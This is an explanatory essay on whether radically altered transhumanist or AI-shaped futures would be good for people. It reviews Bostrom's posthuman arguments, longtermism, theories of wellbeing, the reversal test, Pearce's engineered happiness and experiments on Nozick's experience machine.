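# Would Radically Altered Futures Be Good for People? Objections to Transhumanism and Superintelligence, and the Replies

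## What transhumanists and longtermists propose, and what wellbeing means

Transhumanism is the view that we should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of health, intellect and emotion. Its supporters hope to slow or stop ageing, sharpen thought, lift ordinary mood, and perhaps move minds out of biological bodies. Some also hope that superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, will help bring this about. They believe that life after these changes could be much better than any life today. Critics question whether people would be happy after such large changes to themselves and their surroundings, and whether their happiness would be a kind that anyone now has reason to want.

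*The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay in The American Scholar, dates transhumanism's start as a distinct school to the 1980s. In 1998 about twenty scientists and writers issued a Transhumanist Declaration, which names ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth as the limits to overcome. The signatories admitted serious risks and wanted individuals to have wide choice over which technologies to use, so that anyone could decline them. Max More, one of the movement's leading thinkers, describes transhumanism as partly the study of such technologies' dangers and promise. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a scholarly book, finds this description too modest because transhumanists expect the results to be good on balance, and an inquiry that concluded otherwise would hardly count as transhumanist.

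### Posthuman lives

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as an ear for music or a sense of humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

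A person needs only one posthuman capacity to be posthuman. A woman who stayed vigorous for three hundred years would qualify, even if her mind and temper were ordinary. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, did not qualify, because she had lost much of the vigour of her twenties.

Changes of this size are radical enhancements, which raise an ability far beyond what is now possible for humans. Moderate enhancement stays within or near the present range. Bostrom illustrates both in a story about a gradual transformation. At first your bad knee heals, names come to mind when you need them, and you play saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day, all of which is within the range of people now alive. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, and you talk with your friends in a descendant of English about thoughts that no unenhanced human could have. Few people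 object to healing a knee, so the argument is about the later stage.

The proposals differ in how much they would change a person. Extending healthy life would change her least. A treatment that permanently stopped her cells from ageing would leave her the next day with the same memories, tastes and friends, and much more time to live. Altering mood would change her more. Pain and pleasure now guide what people do, and Bostrom suggests that differently built minds might be guided by degrees of pleasure alone, so that a bad day would still be pleasant, only less so. Greater intellect might mean following a long proof as easily as a shopping list, or inventing art forms that depend on faculties nobody has yet.

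Digital minds are a bigger step. They would run on computers, perhaps as "uploads" that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic, quotes Bostrom on the "rich and happy lives" that vast populations might lead inside computer simulations.

Superintelligent AI could help run the world without altering anyone's brain. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, describe AI agents that may come to make important decisions on behalf of individuals, governments and other institutions. A person could refuse every enhancement and still have her country's budget and her own medical care decided by systems whose reasoning she could not follow.

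### Longtermism, and where it meets transhumanism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. This is close to the wording the philosopher William MacAskill settled on in a later note to *'Longtermism'* (MacAskill 2019). He uses "strong longtermism" only for the view that improving the long-run future is *the* key priority.

The usual argument starts from numbers. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley suppose a mere 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is

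$$0.001 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{10} = 10^{14},$$

or a hundred trillion, more than ten thousand times the number alive today. They add a moral premise, that joy and agony matter equally whenever they occur. It follows, they argue, that the long-run effects of an action will often matter more than anything else about it.

Nobody in this calculation is posthuman. The hundred trillion could be farmers and nurses with lifespans like ours, all of them living on Earth.

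Transhumanism becomes relevant when longtermists ask how good those lives might be. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) did much to spread longtermist ideas, thinks they could be far better than ours. The American Scholar quotes his remark that reaching our full potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". A review in The New York Review of Books cites a similar passage, in which Ord imagines our descendants exploring experiences and ways of thinking beyond our present understanding. Someone who agrees with him will see a future of unaltered humans, however long and peaceful, as a large loss.

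Torres thinks the connection is much tighter than this. In an essay for Current Affairs, Torres argues that longtermist talk of humanity's "potential" amounts to a programme to subjugate nature, replace humanity with a superior posthuman species, colonise the universe and fill it with simulated people. Some longtermists have voiced hopes like these, but longtermism does not commit anyone to them, because the argument from numbers does not depend on them. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a related complaint about the acronym under which Torres groups transhumanism, longtermism and several other movements. People who hold one of these ideas often reject others, and many who worry about advanced AI have never accepted transhumanism.

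Longtermists also disagree about how far their view reaches. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the standard case, which concerns only a few risks and choices, from a broader version in which the far future determines the value of our options in nearly every choice. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic for the sake of ordinary great-grandchildren can accept everything the critics say about posthuman happiness without changing her work.

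Anyone judging these proposals still needs some idea of what makes a life go well. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* uses a simple model in which the value of the future is the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. The essay cites Ord's estimate of 16% for the total risk of existential catastrophe this century. Removing all of that risk would raise the expected value of the future by about 19%. A civilisation that survived but was organised badly for its people could lose a much larger share of the future's value.

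### Three theories of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Giving money to charity may likewise be morally good, but it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver. A future could therefore contain great art, deep science and admirable laws and still be a poor place to live.

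Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites Derek Parfit's 1984 work for this division.

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists only in good and bad experiences. In the simplest version, which Jeremy Bentham defended in the eighteenth century, the value of a pleasure depends only on how long it lasts and how intense it is.

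Preference theory, which many philosophers call desire theory, holds that wellbeing consists in satisfying one's suitably informed preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why they need to be informed with the case of an orphan raised by monks in seclusion. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but chooses to remain a monk. Because he has no conception of the other two lives, his choice is weak evidence about which life would be best for him. So preference theorists tend to ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Anyone now deciding whether to become posthuman is in something like the orphan's position.

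On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person in themselves, not just because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Critics find this high-handed because it seems to imply that something can benefit people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some defenders respond with a hybrid view, on which such goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them.

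In ordinary life the three theories mostly lead to the same judgments. Suppose a woman spends an evening cooking with an old friend she has missed for years. All three theories imply that the evening is good for her, and they differ only on whether that is because she enjoyed it, because she got what she wanted, or because friendship is worth having. Most of the time nobody needs to choose between these explanations. A technology that could produce the pleasure without the friend, or change what she wants, would make that choice necessary, and in extreme cases the theories imply that very different futures would be best.

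Posthumans further complicate the question of what wellbeing is. Most philosophers assume that one account of wellbeing fits every creature whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI systems. A minority think different kinds of being need different accounts. Some objective list theorists are perfectionists, who say that knowledge is good for us because acquiring it perfects human nature. If they are right, it is not obvious what would be good for a being whose nature was no longer human.

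### Five levels of objection

People object to posthumanity for very different reasons, so they often talk past each other. Bostrom sorts the objections into five levels, numbered 0 to 4. The right-hand column below applies each level to an imaginary treatment that stops ageing.

| Level | Bostrom's label | Applied to a treatment that stops ageing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | "It can't be done" | No such treatment will ever work. |
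| 1 | "It is too difficult/costly" | The side effects are too dangerous, or the research takes money from more urgent medicine. |
| 2 | "It would be too bad for society" | The treatment works, and those who can afford it come to dominate those who cannot. |
| 3 | "Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives" | Five hundred healthy years make a worse life than eighty. |
| 4 | "We couldn't benefit" | The long life may be as good or better, but it would be bad for us to turn into beings who live it. |

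Levels 0 to 2 rest on empirical claims. For instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he hoped to live until technologies to reverse ageing arrived in the second decade of this century. They did not arrive, which supports level 0 but has no bearing on whether a much longer life would be worth living.

Level 3 is a claim about value, and it is easy to confuse with Level 4. Bostrom separates them with an imaginary man, Joe Bloggs, who believes that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. That doesn't mean Bloggs would gain by becoming Haydn. If the change wiped out his memories, goals and whole personality, there might be no Bloggs left to benefit.

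Bostrom sets aside levels 0 to 2 and argues only about the last two. He holds that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. The dispute over happiness is also mainly about those two levels. If an altered life would be worse, or would not benefit us, it hardly matters how cheap the technology is or how fairly it is shared.

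The risk of irreversible change cannot be set aside, though. Bostrom's level 1 includes worries about medical side effects, and a doctor who sees bad side effects can usually stop the treatment, but a whole civilisation may be unable to undo a harmful change. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a windy putting green, where the ball rolls about until it drops into a hole and then stays there. Advanced AI could make a state of the world permanent in this way, because systems with great influence over human affairs could copy their own code and outlast any particular machine. This is usually called lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change a set of values or institutions. How bad a lock-in would be depends on levels 3 and 4, since a permanent arrangement is a disaster only if the lives in it are much worse than they could have been.

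Critics raise four main objections to radically altered futures. Some say that engineered happiness would not be real happiness, or not the kind people have reason to want. Others say that the best human goods, including love and achievement, depend on the limits transhumanists hope to remove. A third group fears that an alien and abstract morality would govern such a future, and that people alive today would not recognise its aims as good. The last worry is that a mistake on this scale could permanently spoil most of the good the future might have held.

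## The case that radically altered lives would be better

The fullest argument for posthuman life is still Bostrom's 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", though its conclusions are more modest than its title. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most of us could benefit from becoming posthuman. Neither thesis implies that every posthuman life would be good, and he thinks some would be wretched, as some human lives are. He also allows that a few people might have no good way of making the change.

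Describing a miserable posthuman therefore does not refute either thesis. But because both theses are modest, they give little guidance about what to do. A lottery with one winning ticket in a million could turn out very well for you, but that alone is no reason to buy a ticket.

### Improvement by small steps

Bostrom's story of a gradual transformation, from a healed knee to a 170th birthday, persuades mainly through the order of its changes. Early on, you concentrate better, hear more in music, and feel warmer towards the people you love, all of which some people already enjoy through luck or effort. Bostrom thinks your life has by then improved by any reasonable standard, and you can still enjoy human culture and talk with your neighbours. Later changes take you further in the same directions. By 170 you play a game with your friends that combines dance, humour and art, and it is more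 fun than anything you did in your first hundred years. Anyone who accepts the early changes as improvements but rejects the later ones has to say where the improvement stopped.

This step-by-step argument works only if every step is judged by the same standard, and in the story the standard shifts a little. Early on, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends who discuss things that now seem more significant to you. Judged by your new interests, this is a gain. Your old friends would probably disagree, and you might have disagreed too a year earlier.

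### What people already want

Bostrom puts more weight on evidence about what people want now. He argues that if people already highly value health, understanding and enjoyment, anyone who denies that having much more of them could be good has to reject a great deal of ordinary opinion.

Bostrom's evidence on health includes an American survey in which only 27% of respondents, when asked how long they would like to live, chose 100 or more. Later in the same survey, 64% said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. It is odd that more people favored a long life when it came with restrictions. Bostrom suspects that the first question prompts people to show that they have come to terms with death, while the second sounds like a practical choice.

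Bostrom also thinks we should listen to people who are already old. One study interviewed 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who spoke for them had expected them to trade away much more. Similarly, Bostrom says, many able-bodied people think paraplegia would make life not worth living, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He concedes that the very old might be poor judges if an irrational fear of death sways them. A larger gap in the evidence is that the patients were judging another year or so of life at around 85, and there are no reports of what life is like at 300.

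Bostrom argues that the benefits of greater intelligence do not shrink as the benefits of more money do. A hundred dollars means little to a millionaire, but a gifted musician usually works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. Money and fame explain part of this, so Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, where neither is available, with books, paints and instruments. He guesses that the most gifted would still practise the most. If every gain up to the best human level is worth having, it would be a strange coincidence for the next one to be worthless.

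He admits that this rests on anecdote, and a footnote offers another explanation, that the best musicians may have become so good because they cared unusually strongly about music from the start. If so, their desire for more shows what music is worth to them, but it is weak evidence that a less musical person would benefit from the same ability.

Emotion is the hardest of the three to improve on, because people disagree about which temperament is better. Nearly everyone would want to free a woman from suicidal depression. Bostrom also points to ways people already try to improve their emotions, such as meditating, fighting phobias and trying to be less contemptuous. He leaves open whether anyone could create moods far above the human maximum, as the philosopher David Pearce has proposed. But he suspects that there are valuable emotions our brains cannot produce, and that we are like a child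 who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. Philosophers call falling in love for the first time a transformative experience, meaning that people cannot know beforehand what it is like and that it changes what they care about.

Bostrom acknowledges that none of this is proof, since people can want things that are not worth wanting. He considers a theory on which something is valuable for you if you would value it when perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it, but points out that no one we can ask today meets that description. He claims that the people who come closest tend to favour having more, and that their preference should count until someone shows that it is mistaken.

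He adds an argument from ignorance, in which we are like a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and suggests that so much land probably holds something of great value. The lives open to posthumans similarly outnumber the lives open to us, so it would be surprising if all the best ones were among ours. That seems right, but the larger range probably also includes lives worse than any open to us now, and its size is no evidence of which kind we would reach first.

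### Would it be good for us?

Joe Bloggs might not survive becoming Haydn, but Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman. In his view the case for this is strongest when a change meets seven conditions:

- it adds abilities without removing old ones;
- it happens slowly;
- you freely choose each step;
- you can still use your old abilities from time to time;
- you keep your memories and many of your basic desires;
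- you keep many of your relationships;
- the change makes sense as part of your life story.

A change that missed one or two of these might still be acceptable, he says, since people also survive emigration and religious conversion.

Bostrom's main argument compares becoming posthuman with growing up. If a lenient test of identity counts you as the same person as the infant you once were, then you could probably also become posthuman and remain yourself, because the change need not be any deeper. If a strict test implies that the infant did not survive, then failing to survive in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up. The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that lives of two hundred years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not link their early and late parts. Bostrom again replies by pointing to childhood, since small children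 have no plans for their forties either.

The comparison is a good one, but an infant has very little to lose, whereas a woman of forty has a settled character, a marriage, half-finished work and opinions about the sort of person she wants to be. Bostrom addresses part of this with the example of Bloggs, whose wife strongly wants him to stay human. If his commitment to her is central to his life, becoming posthuman might be bad for him overall, even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom regards Bloggs as a special case, because he thinks most commitments would survive the change and a more capable person could often keep them better. That is plausible for a commitment to finish a book, but less clear for a marriage in which only one partner changes.

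### The reversal test

Many people who hear these arguments still feel that human beings are about right as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check whether that feeling rests on reasons or on status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

Psychologists and economists have found signs of this bias in many settings. One study offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. It is hard to believe that the two groups' needs differed enough to explain these choices.

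Applied to intelligence, the test runs as follows.

1. Someone says that a safe, affordable treatment that made everybody a little more intelligent would have bad consequences overall. People might get bored more easily, perhaps, or invent worse weapons.
2. Ask her whether a treatment that made everybody a little less intelligent would have good consequences.
3. If she says yes, she has passed, and the discussion can turn to her reasons.
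4. If she says no, she believes that any small move from the present level would make things worse. She then owes an explanation of why the present level happens to be the best one nearby.
5. If she has no explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the fourth step starts with $V(\lambda)$, which is how good the consequences are when a trait is at level $\lambda$. If $V$ is a smooth curve, only a few points are local peaks. Almost everywhere else, a small change in the trait in one direction or the other would make the consequences better. The human average would be exactly at a peak only by luck or for some cause.

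Some critics of enhancement pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that genetic selection gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think that parents already have too much. The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well, because it worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth and acknowledged that this could be a reason to want shorter lives than we have now, but did not want them. Bostrom and Ord think the Council owed its readers an argument that the present lifespan is best, and they seem right.

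They also describe a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely we should use it. Years later the poison begins to clear, and if we do nothing, everyone will end up more intelligent than people were before the accident. Hardly anyone would say we should add more poison to prevent this. But then we have accepted the result we would have got by using the therapy when the water was clean, so it is hard to say what would have been wrong with using it then.

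### Where the test gives out

Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways of meeting the challenge. One is that evolution may already have found the optimum. The ratio of heart size to body size, for example, is probably close to ideal, because natural selection would have removed much worse ones. They doubt that this holds for intelligence. Larger brains used to require scarce food and make births more dangerous, but supermarkets and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. Evolution also favours whatever spreads genes, which is often different from what makes a life go well.

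Change can also be more trouble than it is worth. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious benefit, so a person can sensibly oppose making people either taller or shorter. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would have to adjust to higher intelligence only once, while the benefits would last. Risk could be another reason to leave intelligence as it is, but only if the likely losses are larger than the likely gains, and they think smarter people would be better at dealing with dangers such as pandemics.

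Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends one reason for preferring the status quo. He draws on G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something as good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten new ones. Job would be right to want the old ones back, however fine the new ones are. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could argue that either change would damage ways of life she has reason to cherish. Nebel considers this only a partial defense of the status quo, because the reason to preserve may be weaker than the reasons to improve. But it does show that preferring the status quo can be rational even when a better alternative is available.

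Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that critics might in turn suspect enthusiasts of a bias towards whatever is new. Hofmann (2020) develops this idea as "progress bias" in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe.

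Bostrom and Ord's reversal test tends to give a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large. This is its most important limit for transhumanism. They explain in a footnote that a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak, beyond which further change makes things worse. For example, most people in a room at 16°C would like it a little warmer and nobody would like it colder, so 16°C fails the test, but it does not follow that they would like it at 60°C. The test is therefore a strong argument for moderate enhancement and a much weaker one for radical enhancement.

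Bostrom and Ord suggest a way to go further by small steps. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by the therapy and then by recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's, and they challenge the reader to name the point at which we should have kept the poison. The challenge is fair, but a reader who can't name the point may still be right that there is one, just as someone warming a room will want to stop somewhere even if she can't say in advance exactly when.

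### The best moments as evidence

Another argument starts from the best hours of ordinary lives. Bostrom (2008) writes *Letter from Utopia* in the voice of a possible future self who wants the reader to bring it into existence. The future self reminds the reader of a moment of bliss, such as a conversation on a terrace at night or a triumph shared with friends, and of how such moments often make people wonder why life can't always be like that. Within an hour the "ever-falling soot of ordinary life" has covered the moment, and soon the reader can barely remember how it felt.

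Several writers on the long-term future argue that the best moments in people's lives are evidence that life could be far better. These moments show that life can be at least as good as the best experience anyone has had, which is much better than most days. They happen in a brain that runs on about twenty watts, and small changes in its chemistry already make enormous differences to how life feels. It would be remarkable if the best state that such a small organ happens to reach were also the best that any physical system could reach. So minds that were built or altered with care could probably go well beyond what we feel when we are most awake, loving or joyful.

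The first part of this is hard to dispute, but the extrapolation could fail in at least two ways. There may be experiences far more intense than ours that we would have no reason to value more, because human values are too limited to grow with them. It is also uncertain how much of a great moment's value lies in the experience itself, since the triumph with friends was good partly because the friends and the victory were real.

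Such a future is hard to describe. Concrete utopias, with shorter working hours, better cities and fewer quarrels, are easy to want but probably much too modest. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen music, poetry or most of the other benefits we would now name. Sublime utopias avoid this mistake by insisting that the future is beyond our understanding, but they are hard to care about, because calling a life indescribably wonderful gives the reader nothing specific to look forward to. *Letter from Utopia* is mostly a sublime utopia, though it tries to keep the reader's interest by starting from joys she knows and pointing to greater ones of the same kind.

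Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" sets out a rough programme in which humanity first defeats ageing and disease, then expands the mind, then raises wellbeing by changing the parts of the brain that produce suffering. It includes more warnings than critics usually mention. Bostrom says that all emotions have a function, so anyone who removes them should do it carefully, and he advises readers to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well.

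### What about other people?

Health, intelligence and emotional capacity are traits of individuals, but when people say what makes their lives meaningful, most mention their families, friends and partners first. Some writers who share the transhumanists' hopes complain that the movement describes improved individuals in detail but says little about how they would live together.

Bostrom's essay partly supports the complaint. He defines emotional capacity to include responding well to other people, and the 170-year-old he imagines has friends and helps those in trouble. But he assumes a posthuman society that suits its members about as well as ours suits us, and he says he is not predicting one. This assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the question of whether the capacities are valuable, though it leaves out much of what determines whether people are happy.

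Radically altered lives could include better relationships. Friendships could last for centuries. People who are now too anxious or insecure to be close to others might lose those fears, and great-great-grandparents could know their whole families. But better technology doesn't guarantee any of this. As people grow richer, they need their neighbours less and have more time to compete for status, where one person's gain is another's loss. Even people with a posthuman capacity for love might then have too little time for each other.

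### What AI leaders promise

The heads of the largest AI companies now also make promises about human wellbeing, mostly more modest than Bostrom's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. By powerful AI he means systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, millions of which can work at once. He expects them to help cure most diseases, lengthen life, treat mental illness and improve ordinary thinking. He also hopes for less poverty and stronger democracies.

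Amodei avoids talk of uploaded minds and space travel because he thinks it makes the claims seem unreal and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He also lists limits that intelligence alone cannot remove. Cells grow at a fixed speed, for example, and people are slow to change their habits. Evidence about long-term happiness can't be hurried either, since finding out whether people are still glad of a change after thirty years means waiting thirty years.

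Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promises an even more familiar future. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. Yet he expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes, a prediction that Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes with disbelief. According to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he also expects that "we'll all get better stuff" and that the change will be gradual.

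Neither Amodei nor Altman names a theory of wellbeing, but their promises fit some theories better than others. Curing disease is good on all three theories, because sick people enjoy less, get less of what they want and can do less that is worthwhile. Relief from depression is the promise hedonists can explain most directly. Amodei also wants people to have more control over their own biology, which makes most sense if it is good for people to live as they prefer. He discusses work and meaning in a separate section, which a strict hedonist would have little reason to do if people were already healthy, rich and cheerful. Altman's references to families and lakes suggest an objective list theory. The better stuff he promises will improve lives only if people want it on reflection or get lasting enjoyment from it.

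Most of these promises belong to the early part of Bostrom's story, before anyone exceeds the human range. A person can look forward to a cure for dementia and an afternoon at the lake without wanting to become posthuman, so many of the objections to posthuman life do not apply to her. The main exception is greatly extended healthy life, which would by itself make her posthuman.

Critics object mainly to what the promises leave out. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says the central thesis of Altman's essay is that AI is all upside. That criticism would be unfair to Amodei, who calls his essay a sketch of what happens if everything goes right. He has since published a companion essay about the dangers, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Bostrom returned to the subject of a good future in his later book *Deep Utopia*, and now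 writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

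## The objection that engineered happiness is not real happiness

Critics of transhumanism are most suspicious of the plan to make people happier by altering their brains. The philosopher David Pearce has one of the most ambitious versions of this plan, and hopes for moods far above the human maximum. *Superhappiness*, his essay from BLTC, the organisation he founded, begins with the hedonic set point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Pearce argues that unless we raise it, neither unlimited lifespan nor superintelligence will leave us much happier in the long run.

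Pearce expects to raise happiness mainly through genetics. A gene therapy might, for example, give brain cells more of the receptors that respond to the body's own opioids. Parents who can select embryos might also choose children a little more cheerful than themselves, and he thinks even a slight preference for cheerfulness would make the population more cheerful over time.

He wants people to live on "gradients" of wellbeing, so that good events still feel better than bad ones. Someone who prefers Beethoven to Brahms could keep that preference. Boredom might give way to a state that feels merely less interesting than fascination but still prompts a person to find something else to do. He does not want everyone to feel equally wonderful all the time, as they would with "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which he calls effective but indiscriminate.

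The invented figures below show the difference on a scale from 0, the worst mood people now have, to 10, the best.

| | A friend's death | An ordinary day | A wedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People today | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Constant bliss | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A slightly higher set point | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Pearce's long-term hope | 11 | 15 | 19 |

In the last row, the worst day is better than any day we have now, but the gaps between events are the same as ours. Pearce guesses that our descendants' bliss could be billions of times richer than anything in human experience, though he admits that speculating is easy. He also says that relieving suffering is more urgent than any of this.

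### The charge of fraud

The best-known attack on such plans is chapter five of *Beyond Therapy* (2003), by the President's Council on Bioethics. The Council was writing about antidepressants such as Prozac and the better drugs it expected to follow, which are much milder than what Pearce proposes. It mainly feared that drugs would disconnect people's moods from what they do and whom they love. The Council observes that many people will cheat to get happiness, but none of them wants the happiness itself to be a fraud, and it thinks mood drugs threaten to give us "a fraudulent happiness."

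This charge combines a worry about identity with a worry about truthfulness, and it is possible to accept one without the other.

The identity worry is that the person who becomes happy may not be the same person who wanted happiness. The Council discusses Sally, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. She was shy by nature, had been abused by an uncle in childhood, and at forty-one was afraid of nearly everything. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion after eighteen years in the same job, dated several men and married one of them. The Council imagines her husband wondering whom he married and whether she would be the same person without the drug.

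Sally thought that Prozac had let her real personality emerge, and she refused to stop taking it. Kramer adds that the drug did not change her opinions, mannerisms or memories. Her timidity had come from her genes and from an abusive uncle, and it is hard to see why those causes made it more hers than her later confidence. A much bigger or more sudden change might threaten her identity, but so might a big and sudden change to her memory or intellect. The worry about identity is therefore a reason for care with any radical enhancement, and happiness poses no special problem.

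The Council also fears that people whose moods stay the same through the good and bad events of daily life will gradually lose any definite character. This fear is about whether feelings still respond to events, which is the main concern of the truthfulness objection.

The Council's clearest example of an untruthful feeling is a young man on Ecstasy at a party. He tells a woman he has just met that he loves her and wants to marry her. He means it, and what he feels may be indistinguishable from what he will feel when he really falls in love. But nothing about her produced the feeling. The Council calls it fake both because it is untrue and because it is not really his own.

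The Council's other example is St Augustine, who described his struggle to hold back tears when his mother died. The Council asks whether he should have taken a mood-brightening drug, if his doctor had had one, so that he could mourn with less misery. It suspects that he would have lost something by doing so, because people who suffer less than they should at a death risk giving the dead person less significance than she deserves.

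The Council concedes that these drugs are true medicines for people with major depression, and says it would be wrong to claim that patients on Prozac do not really love the husbands or wives they met while taking it. Such drugs may let a patient respond properly to her life for the first time. By this reasoning, a drug is acceptable when it makes feelings fit events better, however artificial it is. But then a healthy man who is gloomier than his circumstances warrant might also respond more truthfully on the right drug.

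Soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, is an older image of fraudulent happiness. It gives pleasure without side effects, whether or not the taker's life is going well. The President's Council on Bioethics points out that Huxley's citizens do not want a better life largely because they have lost the ability to want one. That is frightening, but it is closer to the table's row of tens than to anything Pearce proposes.

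### The experience machine

The Council took for granted that we want more than the feeling of wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the most famous argument for this in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose your experiences in advance from a large library, and once inside, you believe they are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

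Nozick expects most people to refuse, and he suggests three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. We may also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

In a later version, he describes a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family. The critics who praise him mock him in private, his wife is having affairs, and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few parents would want this life for their child, however pleasant it felt.

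Nozick's target is hedonism, and the argument has three steps:

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for you than a real life with less enjoyable experiences.
2. Most people who think about the choice would rather stay in reality, even after setting aside their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is itself good for us.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* stresses that the third step is an inference to the best explanation. Most people value money too, but that does not prove money is good in itself. So the argument gets weaker if people refuse the machine for some other reason. Since 2010, several philosophers have run surveys to find out whether they do.

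### What the experiments found

Felipe De Brigard suspected status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to expose. In 2010 he reversed Nozick's story by asking students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives so far in an experience machine and could now leave. He told one group that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

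Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He gave first-year students at a New Zealand university one of seven scenarios each. In the most carefully balanced one, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Students given it had to say which life would now be best for Boris himself.

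In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris's machine life was much more fun than his real one. Someone might care about reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore gave people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked people what they would choose for themselves, and varied what their friends and families had done.

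| Study | The choice | People asked | Share choosing the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the machine, or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the machine, or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | For Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | For Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
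| Weijers (2019) | For yourself, with the machine far more enjoyable | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2019) | The same, but friends and family have already entered machines of their own | 101 | 68% |

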